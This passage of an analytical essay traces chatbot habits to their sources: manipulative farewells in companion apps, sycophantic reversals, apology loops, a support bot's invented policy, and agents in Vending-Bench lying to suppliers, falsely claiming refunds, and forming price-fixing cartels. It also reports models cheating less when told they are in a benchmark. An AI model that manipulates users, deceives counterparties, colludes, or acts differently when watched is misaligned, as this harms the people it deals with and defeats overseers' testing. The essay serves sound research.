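| PolyBuzz | 59.0% |
| Talkie | 57.0% |
| Replika | 31.0% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The average was 37.4% without Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation. De Freitas and colleagues take the contrast with the other apps as a sign that an app's purpose shapes its behaviour, but this is only a reasonable guess because the sample included just one such app. On three of the apps, the researchers also talked to popular characters, whose descriptions may have specified a clingy or possessive partner, so the behaviour may have been prompted.

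They then measured the effect on people. In one experiment, 1,161 American adults chatted for 15 minutes with Jessie, a companion built on GPT-4, before sending a farewell. Jessie replied with either a polite goodbye or one of five manipulative messages taken from the apps. People could then leave or stay for up to ten more minutes.

| Jessie's reply | Average further messages | Average further seconds |
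|---|---|---|
| A polite goodbye | 0.23 | 16 |
| "I exist solely for you, remember?" | 0.93 | 42 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 0.98 | 43 |
| "I didn't even get an answer!" | 1.46 | 55 |
| "No, you're not going", while grabbing the user's arm | 1.59 | 63 |
| "before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 3.60 | 98 |

The most effective line by far worked like ChatGPT's teasers, holding back a piece of information and relying on curiosity. When the researchers read a sample of the conversations in which people had stayed, everyone who had received this line showed curiosity, typically by asking what the missing information was. Only about 4% reacted negatively.

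Enjoyment did not explain why people stayed longer after any of the replies. Some wrote back because they were angry and wanted to object. Others were being polite, and one participant offered to reconnect after eight in the evening with a chatbot that had described grabbing their arm. Three quarters of the sample repeated that they wanted to leave.

A reward signal that counted messages would score the arm-grabbing about seven times as high as the polite goodbye, and it wouldn't distinguish fascinated users from annoyed ones. In another experiment, De Freitas and colleagues found that manipulative farewells also made people more inclined to drop the app and speak badly of it, especially when the chatbot was needy or coercive. A signal based on return visits might therefore discourage the arm-grabbing, but it would probably be less effective against the curiosity hook, which few people seemed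 to mind.

The experiment can't show that any company trained its app on such a signal, and it doesn't show where the lines came from. The grabbed arm appears between asterisks, as actions do in online role-play, so that line at least has an obvious model in human writing. The researchers also chose the moment when a hook could have the most effect, whereas ChatGPT placed its teasers after ordinary answers, when many users may have had another question anyway.

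Evidence from real conversations suggests the same thing but is harder to interpret. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examines the chat logs of people who talked with chatbots often and at length, some exchanging tens of thousands of messages within months. After either the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long. Chatbots' false claims of sentience also predicted longer conversations. But people who were already absorbed may have been more likely to elicit such messages, so the messages may not have caused the longer conversations.

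### Do newer models still use hooks?

Tests for this kind of behaviour date back to at least 2025, when Esben Kran and colleagues published DarkBench, which used specially written prompts to test chatbots for manipulative design. For *EUDAIMONIA*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) wanted messages closer to those people really send. They searched a public collection of ChatGPT conversations for casual chat that had drawn out harmful social behaviour, then had models rewrite other messages in the same spirit, which gave them 969 opening messages. A judge model checked each new reply for up to nine faults, including flattery, invented personal details and *engagement hooks* (cliffhangers and encouragements to return).

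| Model | Share of all checks failed |
|---|---|
| Grok-3 | 67.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 28.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 27.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 19.2% |
| Grok-4.7 | 13.8% |

Grok went from the worst result to the best in 19 months, while open-weight models from DeepSeek and Alibaba stayed at around 60%. Letting Claude Opus 4.6 reason longer before answering made almost no difference. Differences in pretraining text could explain some of the gaps between companies, but they keep that text secret. The web is unlikely to have become so much less manipulative in 19 months, so most of Grok's improvement presumably came from choices that its developer, xAI, made in selecting the text or after pretraining.

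These scores combine nine faults, and a model can improve overall while getting worse at one of them. Claude Opus 5.5 failed to disclose that it was an AI 16 percentage points more often than Opus 4.7 did. So GPT-6 Astra's low total doesn't show that it has stopped writing cliffhangers. Huang and colleagues also selected messages that had already provoked bad replies from some model, which makes the rates much higher than they would be in everyday use.

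The test is also poorly suited to the teasers, because Huang and colleagues kept only casual chat and filtered out requests for practical help, which is where people met the teasers. They would probably have filtered out a question about raking a yard or replacing a heart valve. The blogger's yard question would be a better test, but someone would have to put it to the current models through the ChatGPT website, with whatever instructions OpenAI now gives them.

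## Customer-service apologies, promises and invented policies

Engagement hooks usually follow an answer that went well, but the customer-service script begins when something has gone wrong, often when a user says the assistant's answer is mistaken. A human agent handling a complaint typically apologises, reassures the customer, cites a policy, promises to follow up and closes the conversation. Assistants sometimes do the same when they have no correction to offer, no policy to cite and no way to follow up.

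Assistants could have learned these moves from four sources. Pretraining text contains a lot of service writing, such as the hotel replies that Ho studied. Post-training adds example answers by annotators (people whom developers pay to write and rate replies) and a reward that may favour politeness. The fourth, newer source is the chatbot conversations that people have posted online in large numbers since late 2022, which have made "I apologize for the confusion" part of a new genre, the transcript of an earlier assistant.

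### Apologies that correct nothing

*Who's Sorry Now* (2025) compares three styles of chatbot apology and divides each into an apology and a repair. In an apology loop, the assistant never makes the repair. The user points out an error, the assistant apologises and gives another wrong answer, and the user has to complain again.

Melanie Warrick, co-founder of a healthcare AI company, had a similar experience with customer support at Cursor, an AI-powered code editor. She had an error message that never cleared. She told Goldman (2025), in *A customer support AI went rogue*, that support sent "the same canned, likely AI-generated response multiple times", and she stopped using the product.

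A model may apologize for an error and then repeat it, partly because it can't find the mistake. *Where Did We Go Wrong?* (2026) reviews evidence that models rely too heavily on their own earlier turns, including wrong ones. They struggle to correct themselves without outside help, but often succeed once someone tells them where the error is. A user who writes only "that's wrong" hasn't told them where it is. This doesn't explain the apology, since the model could just as well write that it is stuck.

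Reward during training could explain why assistants apologise. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (Ammari, Chen and colleagues, 2025) analysed 10,536 messages that 36 undergraduates donated from their ChatGPT histories. An apology from ChatGPT was a better predictor of a student returning the following week than any completed task. When ChatGPT declined a task without trying it, engagement suffered at least as much as it did after outright errors. A reward based on return visits would therefore favour apologising over admitting that a task is too hard.

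However, students mostly get apologies by complaining, and a student who bothers to complain may already intend to keep using the tool. Ammari and colleagues also attribute the effect to breakdowns that ChatGPT acknowledged and then repaired, so the effect may not extend to loops. No published study appears to count how often loops happen.

### Giving up a right answer

About half of the hotel replies denied the guest's problem, but assistants often concede mistakes they haven't made. This is a reason to doubt that they learned the habit from such replies.

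*No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) reports how often a small Qwen model and a small Llama model changed their answers when a user pushed back. When their first answer was right, they switched to a wrong one 41.8% and 43.1% of the time, respectively. When it was wrong, they switched to the right one only 12.5% and 14.0% of the time. A plain "Are you sure?" had more effect on the Qwen model than an appeal to authority or emotion.

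Larger models generally handle pushback better. In *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026), once models reached 7 or 8 billion parameters, pushback corrected about as many wrong answers as it turned right answers wrong. Models give in more readily to counterarguments than to expressions of doubt. *Who Flips?* (2026) reports that counterarguments overturned between 17.5% and 97.3% of right answers, depending on the model.

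Rates like these can be misleading, because a model may change its answer for a good reason or whenever it gets a second try. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, replayed the same conversations with and without the user's objection, about 760,000 times, on eleven commercial models. The table shows how many percentage points more often the models reversed their verdicts on 240 short moral stories when the user objected.

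| Model | User states the opposite opinion | User mildly disputes the answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 38.1 | 4.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25.5 | 4.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.1 | 21.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.9 | 15.2 |

The models that gave way most to an opinion were fairly steady under mild doubt. The other two gave way more to mild doubt and were fairly steady when given an opinion. Claude Opus 5 didn't give way in either case.

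Moral stories have no agreed right answer, so Huang and Zhang also used arithmetic. Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed its working in 15% of replies without an objection and in 70% to 91% under most of the polite objections. At least 84% of the replies with working reached the right conclusion. Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly reversed itself without recalculating, and an opposing opinion made it abandon right answers more often than wrong ones. In one conversation it announced a recalculation, showed none and gave a new wrong value. Both models' replies looked like service recoveries, but usually only Sonnet reworked the problem.

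Studies disagree about where this habit starts. The base models that Yang and colleagues tested gave up right answers even more often than the finished ones. But *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which models largely didn't give in to a bare challenge until after post-training. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) also summarises a 2025 benchmark in which alignment training made 17 models more likely to conform. The results may depend on whether researchers subtract the cases where a model changes its answer without any objection.

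### The policy that Sam made up

In April 2025, Cursor began logging users out when they switched between devices. When one user wrote to support, an AI bot named "Sam" replied by email that this was "expected behavior" under a new policy. No such policy existed, but according to eWeek, the email described "one device per subscription as a core security feature".

Some users had cancelled their subscriptions by the time Michael Truell, Cursor's co-founder, wrote on Reddit, "Hey! We have no such policy". The real cause seems to have been a timing fault on slow connections, according to Slashdot's *Cursor AI's Own Support Bot Hallucinated Its Usage Policy*, which quotes The Register. The company refunded the user and began labelling the AI's emails.

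Ordinary factual error explains much of this. The bot apparently had no information about the fault, and language models often fill such gaps with plausible guesses. A device limit was plausible because many software companies have one.

Sam, the support bot, could have guessed at a bug or a browser setting, or written that it didn't know, instead of inventing a policy. Support emails often explain an odd restriction by citing a rule, and they sound confident because the person writing can look the rule up. Sam may have cited a policy because it had learned this pattern. The policy was false because Sam lacked the real information. Example answers used in training may also have contributed, if annotators seldom wrote "I don't know". A reward for politeness is a poor explanation, since a polite agent would be unlikely to invent a restriction. Sam's instructions could also have told it to answer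 from company policy, but the public accounts don't include them.

One could test the influence of the customer-service script by giving a model the same facts twice, once as a customer's email and once as an engineer's bug report. If the model blames a policy in its reply to the email and a fault in its reply to the bug report, the genre is influencing its explanation.

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, is an older case often cited alongside Cursor's. On 11 November 2022, the day Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, a chatbot on Air Canada's website told Moffatt that bereaved passengers who had already travelled could apply for a reduced fare within 90 days. The chatbot linked to a page that ruled this out. The tribunal ordered the airline to pay $650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees. It called the airline's argument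 that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions "a remarkable submission".

This may not be an AI hallucination, though an executive in Goldman's article lists it as one. Moffatt used the chatbot before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked. The law firm McMillan's *A Word of Caution* notes that it isn't clear whether the chatbot used AI. If an employee wrote the sentence, it was an ordinary website mistake, and none of the four sources applies. The airline's human staff followed the service script more closely. A representative admitted to "misleading words", pointed to the correct page and promised an update, and the airline offered a $200 coupon.

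### A shopkeeper in a blazer

In Project Vend, an AI assistant served customers for months. In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The agent, which they nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers over Slack, which Anthropic uses for internal messaging.

An employee questioned the point of Claudius offering a 25% staff discount when 99% of its customers were staff. Claudius began its reply with "You make an excellent point!" After further discussion, it announced a plan to drop discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. This looks like an empty service promise, but poor memory could also explain it, because the shop's full history didn't fit into the model's context and Claudius had to rely on notes.

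On 31 March, Claudius described a conversation about restocking with a nonexistent Andon Labs employee named Sarah. When a real employee pointed this out, it threatened to find "alternative options for restocking services". Overnight it claimed to have signed a contract in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the home of the Simpsons. In the morning it promised customers that it would deliver their goods itself, in a blue blazer and a red tie.

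Employees objected that a language model can't wear clothes. Claudius tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security team, then noticed that it was April Fool's Day. Its notes described a meeting that never took place, where security explained that someone had, as a joke, modified Claudius to believe it was human. Claudius then went back to work.

Anthropic doesn't know what triggered the episode. Of the four sources, pretraining text is the most convincing explanation here. Annotators and earlier assistants had little reason to describe an assistant's tie, and it is hard to see how a reward for politeness would produce such a description. The system prompt probably helped. It begins "You are the owner of a vending machine", as quoted in Willison's *Project Vend*, and nearly every shop owner in human writing has a body. If the Assistant draws on human characters, as Anthropic argues, the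 Simpsons' address suggests that some of those characters came from television comedy as well as from shops.

Other errors can be explained without a customer-service script. For a time, Claudius told customers to pay into a Venmo account that it had invented. A shop has to tell customers where to pay, but the invented account was just a false detail.

After repeatedly failing to fix a setup problem, Google's Gemini told a developer to hire a freelancer and "send me the invoice. I will pay it." PC Gamer's *Google's self-loathing Gemini chatbot admits to being wrong 'every single time'* suggests that the training data may have contained many people offering money to put things right. Compensation is also standard in replies to customer complaints. Human agents usually offer it on behalf of a company that can pay, but Gemini reproduced the offer with no means of paying.

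Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes the project's second phase, which used Claude Sonnet 4 and later 4.5. One of the most useful changes was to make Claudius check prices and delivery times before it replied. In the first phase, it had tended to quote a low price and an optimistic delivery date without checking. The checks made its quotes more realistic, with higher prices and longer waits. So missing information probably caused many of the bad promises, and the habit of sounding helpful made them err in the customer's favour.

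Claudius's generosity was harder to remove. Anthropic gave it a manager, another Claude agent called Seymour Cash, which cut discounts by about 80%. But Cash also tripled the number of refunds, doubled the store credits and approved about eight times as many requests for lenient treatment as it refused. Anthropic suspects that training the agents to be helpful made them behave like a friend who wants to be nice. This suggests that the habit comes more from the example answers and rewards used in training than from customer-service text, since real shops train their staff to protect profit margins.

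In the second phase, Claudius also used a real policy as a convenient excuse. After a report of shoplifting, it tried to hire an employee as a security officer at $10 an hour. Another employee pointed out that it had no authority to do so and that the wage was below California's minimum. Claudius replied, "This would need CEO approval anyway…" Cash, the CEO, had already ruled that financial decisions required its approval.

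The two agents had the most trouble ending their conversations, and sometimes exchanged messages all night. Cash would announce an "ULTIMATE FINAL ACHIEVEMENT", and Claudius would answer with "the ultimate final response and conclusion". Each agent treated the other's farewell as a message that needed an answer, whereas a person would eventually have stopped replying. Anthropic compares this to a drift into spiritual talk that it had seen in other Claude models, so the cause probably isn't specific to running a shop. Firmer instructions eventually dealt with the repeated farewells.

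### Gemini's self-reproach

In the summer of 2025, a developer left Gemini to debug a program and returned to a log of increasingly despairing messages. PC Gamer's *Google's Gemini AI tells a Redditor it's 'cautiously optimistic'* describes the log. Gemini sounded hopeful at first, called itself "an absolute fool" two attempts later, and went on to predict a stroke and a mental breakdown. It then called itself a disgrace to its profession, its family, its species and all possible and impossible universes, and finally wrote "I am a disgrace" 86 times in a row.

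Unlike a service apology, which focuses on the customer and moves towards a resolution, this log is about the speaker's own failure and gets steadily worse. That is closer to what a frustrated programmer writes. PC Gamer suspects that Gemini learned it from such programmers, though nobody appears to have searched the training data. The two genres can also mix. Futurism quotes Gemini apologising to another user for "the frustrating and unproductive experience I have created", which sounds like customer service.

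Logan Kilpatrick, who leads Google's AI products, called the behaviour "an annoying infinite looping bug". That fits the 86 repetitions, because each repetition makes another more likely. It doesn't explain why the repeated line was about disgrace, or why the text in the log had become so gloomy before the loop began.

In *Gemma Needs Help*, Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026) studied the origin of distress in Gemma, Google's family of open models. They gave models impossible number puzzles and other questions, and rejected every answer. Gemma 3 27B showed strong distress in more than 70% of eight-turn conversations, compared with under 1% for models from other companies.

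They then reworded partial replies to remove Gemma's style and had the base and post-trained versions of Gemma, Qwen and OLMo continue the same text. The three base models behaved much alike. When the opening was calm, Gemma's base model expressed strong frustration in 2% of continuations and its post-trained version in 6%, while the post-trained Qwen and OLMo never did. All three models had evidently learned the language of frustration in pretraining, but only Gemma's post-training made it more common.

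Soligo and colleagues cut strongly frustrated responses from 35% to 0.3% by training on only 280 pairs of calm and frustrated replies. In a 2026 post, Dhoot and Shah found that Gemma 4 expressed far less frustration than Gemma 3, for reasons they couldn't identify. When they inserted frustrated replies into Gemma 4's side of a conversation, it returned to a calmer tone, whereas Gemma 3 had stayed frustrated in tone. A model therefore doesn't have to continue in the genre of its earlier replies.

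### Learning to apologise from other chatbots

The clearest sign that assistants learn from each other's transcripts is a model that names the wrong company. In December 2023, xAI's Grok refused a request by citing company policy, as a customer-service script would, but the policy it cited was OpenAI's. Igor Babuschkin, an engineer at xAI, explained on X that the web was full of ChatGPT's output and that Grok's training had accidentally picked some up.

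OpenAI's name makes the source easy to recognise, as the subtitling credit did for Whisper, but "I apologize for the confusion" could come from a person or a model. Truell himself wrote "Apologies about the confusion here" when he answered Cursor's customers. A mistaken name also can't show how the text got into the training data, since some developers deliberately train on another model's replies.

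Habits can pass between models through text that doesn't display them. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* reports that OLMo 3's tendency to abandon an answer when challenged more than doubled during preference training. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) examines the same increase. Its researchers used a language model to search the training pairs for sycophantic replies, and separately filtered out 30,000 suspicious pairs, but could not find the cause.

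The models that had written the replies predicted sycophancy better. The new model became more sycophantic the more readily the models behind the preferred replies gave way to users, compared with the models behind the rejected ones. Deleting every visible apology from the training data might therefore not remove the habit. Yang and colleagues also tested the same OLMo model and attributed much less of the sycophancy to preference training. The challenges differed, though, and one used in this work orders the model to "Acknowledge the mistake", which may make it concede more often than a milder objection would.

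Service habits easily pass the first of the four checks, because human service writing and chatbot transcripts are common online. Soligo and colleagues ran the second check for distress, but nobody seems to have run it for invented policies or false promises. Outside researchers can't run the third on Sam or Claudius, because their developers haven't published their post-training data.

The fourth would be unusually practical here, because web pages have dates and those from before December 2022 contain almost no ChatGPT conversations. One could train two small models, one on pages from 2021 and the other on pages from 2025, with the subjects matched as closely as possible. Both would get the same post-training, with every apology removed and all the replies written by people. If only the later model apologises for the confusion when a user objects, it probably learned to do so from earlier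 assistants. If both do, human service writing is enough to explain the habit. If neither does, the example answers and rewards left out of this post-training become the most likely causes.

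## Bargaining and scam tactics in agents that trade

Claudius, the AI shopkeeper in Project Vend, lost money by being too generous. Andon Labs also tests models in a simulated version of the business, where several newer models have instead invented rival offers, lied about refunds and fixed prices with competitors, although they had been told only to make a profit.

Five familiar tactics can help an agent that wants a good price:

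- *Anchoring* means opening with an extreme figure so that later offers stay close to it.
- A false rival offer makes the other side afraid of losing the deal.
- Invented urgency leaves the other side less time to compare prices.
- Stalling delays a payment or refund until the other side gives up.
- Collusion keeps prices high by agreement between competitors.

A model could be recalling these tactics from business writing or working them out from its goal. Schank drew this distinction between following a script and planning.

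### A simulated year with a vending machine

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* gives a model $500 and a vending machine in San Francisco for one simulated year. The model searches for suppliers, emails them to negotiate prices, stocks the machine and answers customers. It must pay a $2 daily fee, and missing more than ten days in a row ends the run. A full year takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages.

Under the system prompt, the agent is called Charles Paxton and will be "judged solely on" its bank account balance. The published part of the prompt contains no instruction to lie, so the agent's lies count as unprompted, but the agent also gets no reward for honesty. Some of the simulated suppliers quote unreasonable prices or try a bait-and-switch. The agent may therefore see many such tactics in its inbox, and could copy them from there without drawing on its training text.

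In a second version, Vending-Bench Arena, several models run vending machines at the same location. They can email and trade with each other, but each is scored separately.

### What Claude Opus 4.6 did

Claude Opus 4.6 finished its simulated year with an average of about $8,018, above the previous record of $5,478. The website Claude World describes how the model got some of its low prices. Claude told one supplier that it was a loyal customer who bought more than 500 units a month "exclusively from you", although it had also been ordering from competitors. The supplier cut its price by 40%. Claude also cited quotes for chips from rival suppliers, but those quotes appeared nowhere in the simulation.

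In the Arena, Claude recruited all three competitors into a price-fixing cartel. Bottled water went up to $3, and Claude wrote "My pricing coordination worked!", according to Futurism. It also sent competitors to expensive suppliers and denied doing so months later, and it sold chocolate bars at a large markup to rivals who had run short.

Reports on the refunds describe Claude both refusing to pay and lying about having paid. In its review of the year, Claude listed "Refund Avoidance" among its successes and estimated that this had saved hundreds of dollars. Inc. mentions a customer to whom Claude offered $3.50 before changing its mind, and *Claude Opus 4.6 Reasons More Over Harder Problems* says that Claude told a customer it had processed a refund when it hadn't. Andon Labs confirmed the lying in a later post, *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026), which attributes it to Opus 4.7 and Mythos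 Preview as well.

### Honest and dishonest successors

Lying has come and gone as models have become more capable, so it isn't simply what a capable model does when told to maximise profit. In May 2026, Andon Labs found no deception by Claude Opus 4.8, although it still fixed prices. In one run, it considered whether collusion was "something I'd get reported for", decided that the rules allowed it, and raised its main drink prices by about 34%.

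Opus 4.8 was also easy to cheat. It sent fraudulent wholesalers about thirty times as much money as Opus 4.7 had, including more than $9,000 in one run for a "membership". One might expect this from Anthropic's persona selection model, since training that makes the Assistant more honest could also make it more trusting. But Opus 4.8 did worse at most parts of the job, and Andon Labs suspects that long reasoning kept pushing earlier events out of its memory.

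Lying returned with the next model, Claude Fable 5, which told a supplier about a cheaper distributor that didn't exist, according to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026). In separate business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. It also sent about six times as many emails to other agents, but this explains only part of the difference, because a larger share of its emails proposed coordination.

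*Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом* (Sizov, 2026) retells TechCrunch's account of a July competition between Claude Opus 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Moonshot's Kimi K3. All the models were buying drinks at $1.50. Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15 and promised that everyone would sell out at a profit within days. When the others agreed, Sol cut its own price to $2.14, and Opus's water sales fell to zero overnight.

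At $2.15, each bottle earns the seller 65 cents. If three sellers charged that price and shared 300 customers equally, each would make $65. A seller who undercut the others by a cent would earn 64 cents a bottle but could sell to all 300 customers and make $192, because Arena customers nearly always choose the cheapest machine. Sol could have worked out this advantage without having read about cartels.

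Sol's next move is harder to explain by profit. When Opus matched the $2.14 price, Sol complained to the simulation's management and demanded a penalty, although Sol had broken the agreement first. Management answered every message with the same noncommittal sentence. Complaining took almost no effort, so it may still have been worth a try, but the complaint also reads like the indignation of a cheated business partner.

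By September, two of OpenAI's newest models were making the most money. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) counts a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in its context or its reasoning shows it made the figure up on purpose.

| Model | Average final balance | Conduct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers, kept goods it hadn't been charged for |
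| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Proposed or joined cartels in all six Arena games |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, refused most refunds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers, refused refunds, never colluded |

TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* adds that Opus 5 had invented supplier bids and broken agreements with its rivals.

The most successful model was honest, so lying isn't necessary for a high score. Lying may still have helped the models that did it. For example, Opus 5.5 falsely quoted a price of $1.00 for sodas when it had been paying $1.35, and a supplier matched the false price.

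The differences between models also suggest that post-training has a large effect. GPT-6 Sol was the first GPT model that Andon Labs had caught lying to suppliers, while GPT-6 Astra, from the same generation, never lied to them. It is unlikely that only one of the two was pretrained on text about haggling.

In the newest result, reported by the Chinese outlet Xinzhiyuan in *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), Claude Fable 5.2 recognised the benchmark and remembered details from the paper about it. It suspected that failing suppliers were traps and that complaining customers were test questions. It placed small orders, bargained weakly and came twelfth. A low rate of sharp practice from such a model would be weak evidence of how it would treat a real supplier.

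### Agents on both sides of a sale

Salesforce, a business software company, has studied what happens when both the buyer and the seller are AI agents. Its December 2026 post *When Agents Meet*, by Venkit, Wu and colleagues, summarises three sets of experiments. In the bargaining experiments, reported in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) had agents negotiate ten terms of a car sale, including price, delivery date, colour and warranty.

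Each agent had private weights for how much it cared about each term. The researchers scored the result for each side from 0 (no better than walking away) to 1 (its ideal deal). They ran 100 negotiations in each of four conditions with the open model Qwen3-235B, then repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-R1. In some conditions, an agent received a ranked list of the other side's priorities.

| Who knew the other side's priorities | Buyer's score | Seller's score | Failed deals |
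|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% |
| Buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% |
| Seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% |

These sellers did worse when they knew what the buyer wanted, because they used the information to please the buyer. A shrewd seller should do better with the same information.

To see how this happened, Cosentino and colleagues compared each agent's successive offers, measuring how far the agent moved towards what it thought the other side wanted and its average gain on its own top priorities. Suppose all terms run from 0 to 1, and a seller's two priorities are a high price and a late delivery date. If the seller lowers the price by 0.2 and asks for nothing in return, its average gain is (−0.2 + 0) / 2 = −0.1. If it also pushes the delivery date back by 0.4, its average gain is (−0.2 + 0.4) / 2 = +0.1. When agents made a concession,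 their average gain was usually near zero or negative.

The researchers then required agents to name something to give and something to ask for before each offer. This is standard negotiating advice, but it didn't make the deals more efficient. Among agents who knew each other's priorities, the share of failed deals rose from 13% to 20%.

Anchoring did appear, though perhaps not as a deliberate tactic. In the 123 deals for a sedan, the opening price predicted the final price much better than either side's weights did. An agent that had planned its bargaining would have relied more on the weights. These agents may instead have been continuing a haggling conversation in the usual way, since people usually settle near the opening price.

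The most interesting result for genre scripts is that buyers got their way more often than sellers. The researchers drew both sides' preferences on terms such as the interior finish at random in the same way, so neither side had more reason to insist. Yet when the two disagreed on these terms, buyers got their choice in 63% to 91% of cases, and sellers who gave way didn't get a noticeably higher price in return. The same model played both parts, so the label "seller" may have led it to act like a shop assistant trying to satisfy a customer. Post-training could also have taught it to do this, and the two sides did have different incentives on price.

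These sellers behave very differently from the ruthless agents of Vending-Bench, but the models and instructions also differ. An agent told it will be judged only on its bank balance has a reason to bargain hard, while one simply asked to sell a car may fall back on the Assistant's usual helpfulness. So models don't seem to follow a haggling script whenever something is for sale.

Buying agents in Microsoft's Magentic Marketplace, a simulated market released in 2025, showed a related weakness. They strongly favoured the first proposal they received, which made a fast reply worth 10 to 30 times as much to a seller as a better offer. The researchers also gave sellers manipulative tactics, such as appeals to authority and to the fear of missing out, and some models were much easier to influence than others. Because the researchers chose those tactics, the experiment measures how buyers respond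 to manipulation and can't show whether sellers would think of it themselves.

Most of Salesforce's work on persuasion also studies prompted behaviour. In 450 scenarios, a seller agent was assigned to change a buyer agent's mind, for example from a BMW to a Tesla. In sales scenarios, adding pictures made the pitch about 17% more effective. One exception comes from the company's simulated social networks. Venkit and colleagues put one or two persuaders into networks of 18 to 42 agents, and agents who had been persuaded began repeating the argument to others without being told to. They had picked up the pitch from their context, a much more direct source than pretraining.

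### Recalled or worked out?

Some evidence could help show whether an agent is deceptive because it recalls a tactic from pretraining or because it has calculated that lying pays. If the tactic is recalled, the agent should sometimes keep using it even when it loses money. The tactic should also appear in stock phrases, whether or not they fit, and become rarer when the setting no longer looks like a business, even if the payoffs stay the same.

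There is some evidence that agents keep using tactics that lose them money. In the Arena, Opus 4.8 priced its Coke well above its competitors' and refused to lower the price after sales had stopped, explaining this as "premium positioning". The phrase comes from marketing, and the strategy makes little sense when the cans are identical and customers choose the cheapest. However, this is a pricing strategy, not a lie, and a model with a poor memory might also keep its price high because it hasn't noticed that its sales have stopped.

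A clearer stock phrase comes from *When Does Personality Composition Matter for Multi-Agent LLM Teams?* (2026), in which GPT-4o played both sides of a sale with different personalities. A disagreeable seller wanted $50 for a replacement air-conditioner remote and cited its "high demand and limited availability", though high demand for such an item seems unlikely. When both sides were disagreeable, only 1% of negotiations ended in a deal, so the hard sell rarely worked. The phrase looks very much like recall, but the researchers had assigned the personality, and scarcity is an obvious thing for a pushy seller to mention.

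The best evidence that the models acted from calculation is their written reasoning. Fable 5 described one price agreement as risky, "but the payoff could be significant". For another, it wrote that the worst outcome was its rival ignoring the proposal, and that the agreement could pass as "market stabilization". The phrase sounds like a euphemism from its training text, but the model chose it to disguise the agreement. Written reasoning doesn't always reflect what drives a model, though here it at least matches what the model did.

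In a more precise example, Opus 5.5 estimated that it had been paying about 1.2 times a benchmark price and decided to aim for 0.95 times the benchmark, or about 79% of what it had been paying. It then sent a new supplier a list of prices that it claimed its previous distributor had charged. Every price on the list was 78% to 80% of what it had really paid.

This shows that Opus calculated the numbers, but not where the lie came from. In the reasoning that Andon Labs quotes, Opus works out a target price. It could have asked for that price openly, but instead presented it as a former supplier's price list, which is a very familiar haggling tactic. Opus may have recalled the tactic and calculated the figures to use with it, much as a human buyer who has learned to bluff would.

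Fable 5 lied and colluded but would not commit insurance fraud, even when Andon Labs tried to get it to. Either calculation or attitudes absorbed from text could explain this. Andon Labs speculates that the model avoids whatever is easiest to detect, which would be a calculation. But business writing often treats bluffing about a rival's price as normal negotiation, while insurance fraud nearly always appears as a crime, so a model that had absorbed those attitudes would behave the same way.

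No published study appears to have renamed the setting of a trading task while keeping the payoffs fixed. *Deal Me Maybe* (2026), one of the nearest experiments, instead assigned emotions to buyers and sellers, and happy buyers got worse prices than fearful ones. A description can therefore change how an agent bargains without changing its payoffs, but telling an agent to be happy also tells it to behave differently.

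Outside trading, peralice (2026) gave models a task with a tempting shortcut in the blog post *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*. Adding one line saying that the environment belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour cut Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. The task was the same, but a calculating model would also cheat less if it thought someone was checking, so a fair test would have to change the setting without hinting that the model was being watched.

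Such a test could use a modified Vending-Bench. In one version, suppliers would match a false quote, and in another they would ask for proof and charge liars more. Each version would also have a neutrally worded copy in which programs exchange storage space for points, with no mention of shops, suppliers or money.

| Version | If the agent recalls a playbook | If the agent works out what pays |
|---|---|---|
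| Business wording, lies pay | Many false quotes | Many false quotes |
| Business wording, lies cost money | Many, even after losses | Few, once it has seen the cost |
| Neutral wording, lies pay | Few | Many |
| Neutral wording, lies cost money | Few | Few |

The second and third rows are the informative ones. Extra haggling could be measured the same way. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) uses a model from game theory in which rational agents settle within two rounds whenever both can gain. If agents haggled longer with business wording than with neutral wording, and this left both sides worse off, they would probably be acting out a negotiation.

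The test cannot rule out reward training as the source, because a habit strengthened by reward would also persist after it stopped being useful. Researchers would need to run the test on an open model before and after reinforcement learning. If the false quotes were already common before that training, and only with business wording, pretraining text would be the more likely source. A very capable model might also recognise the neutral version as a negotiation.

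### Scam patter

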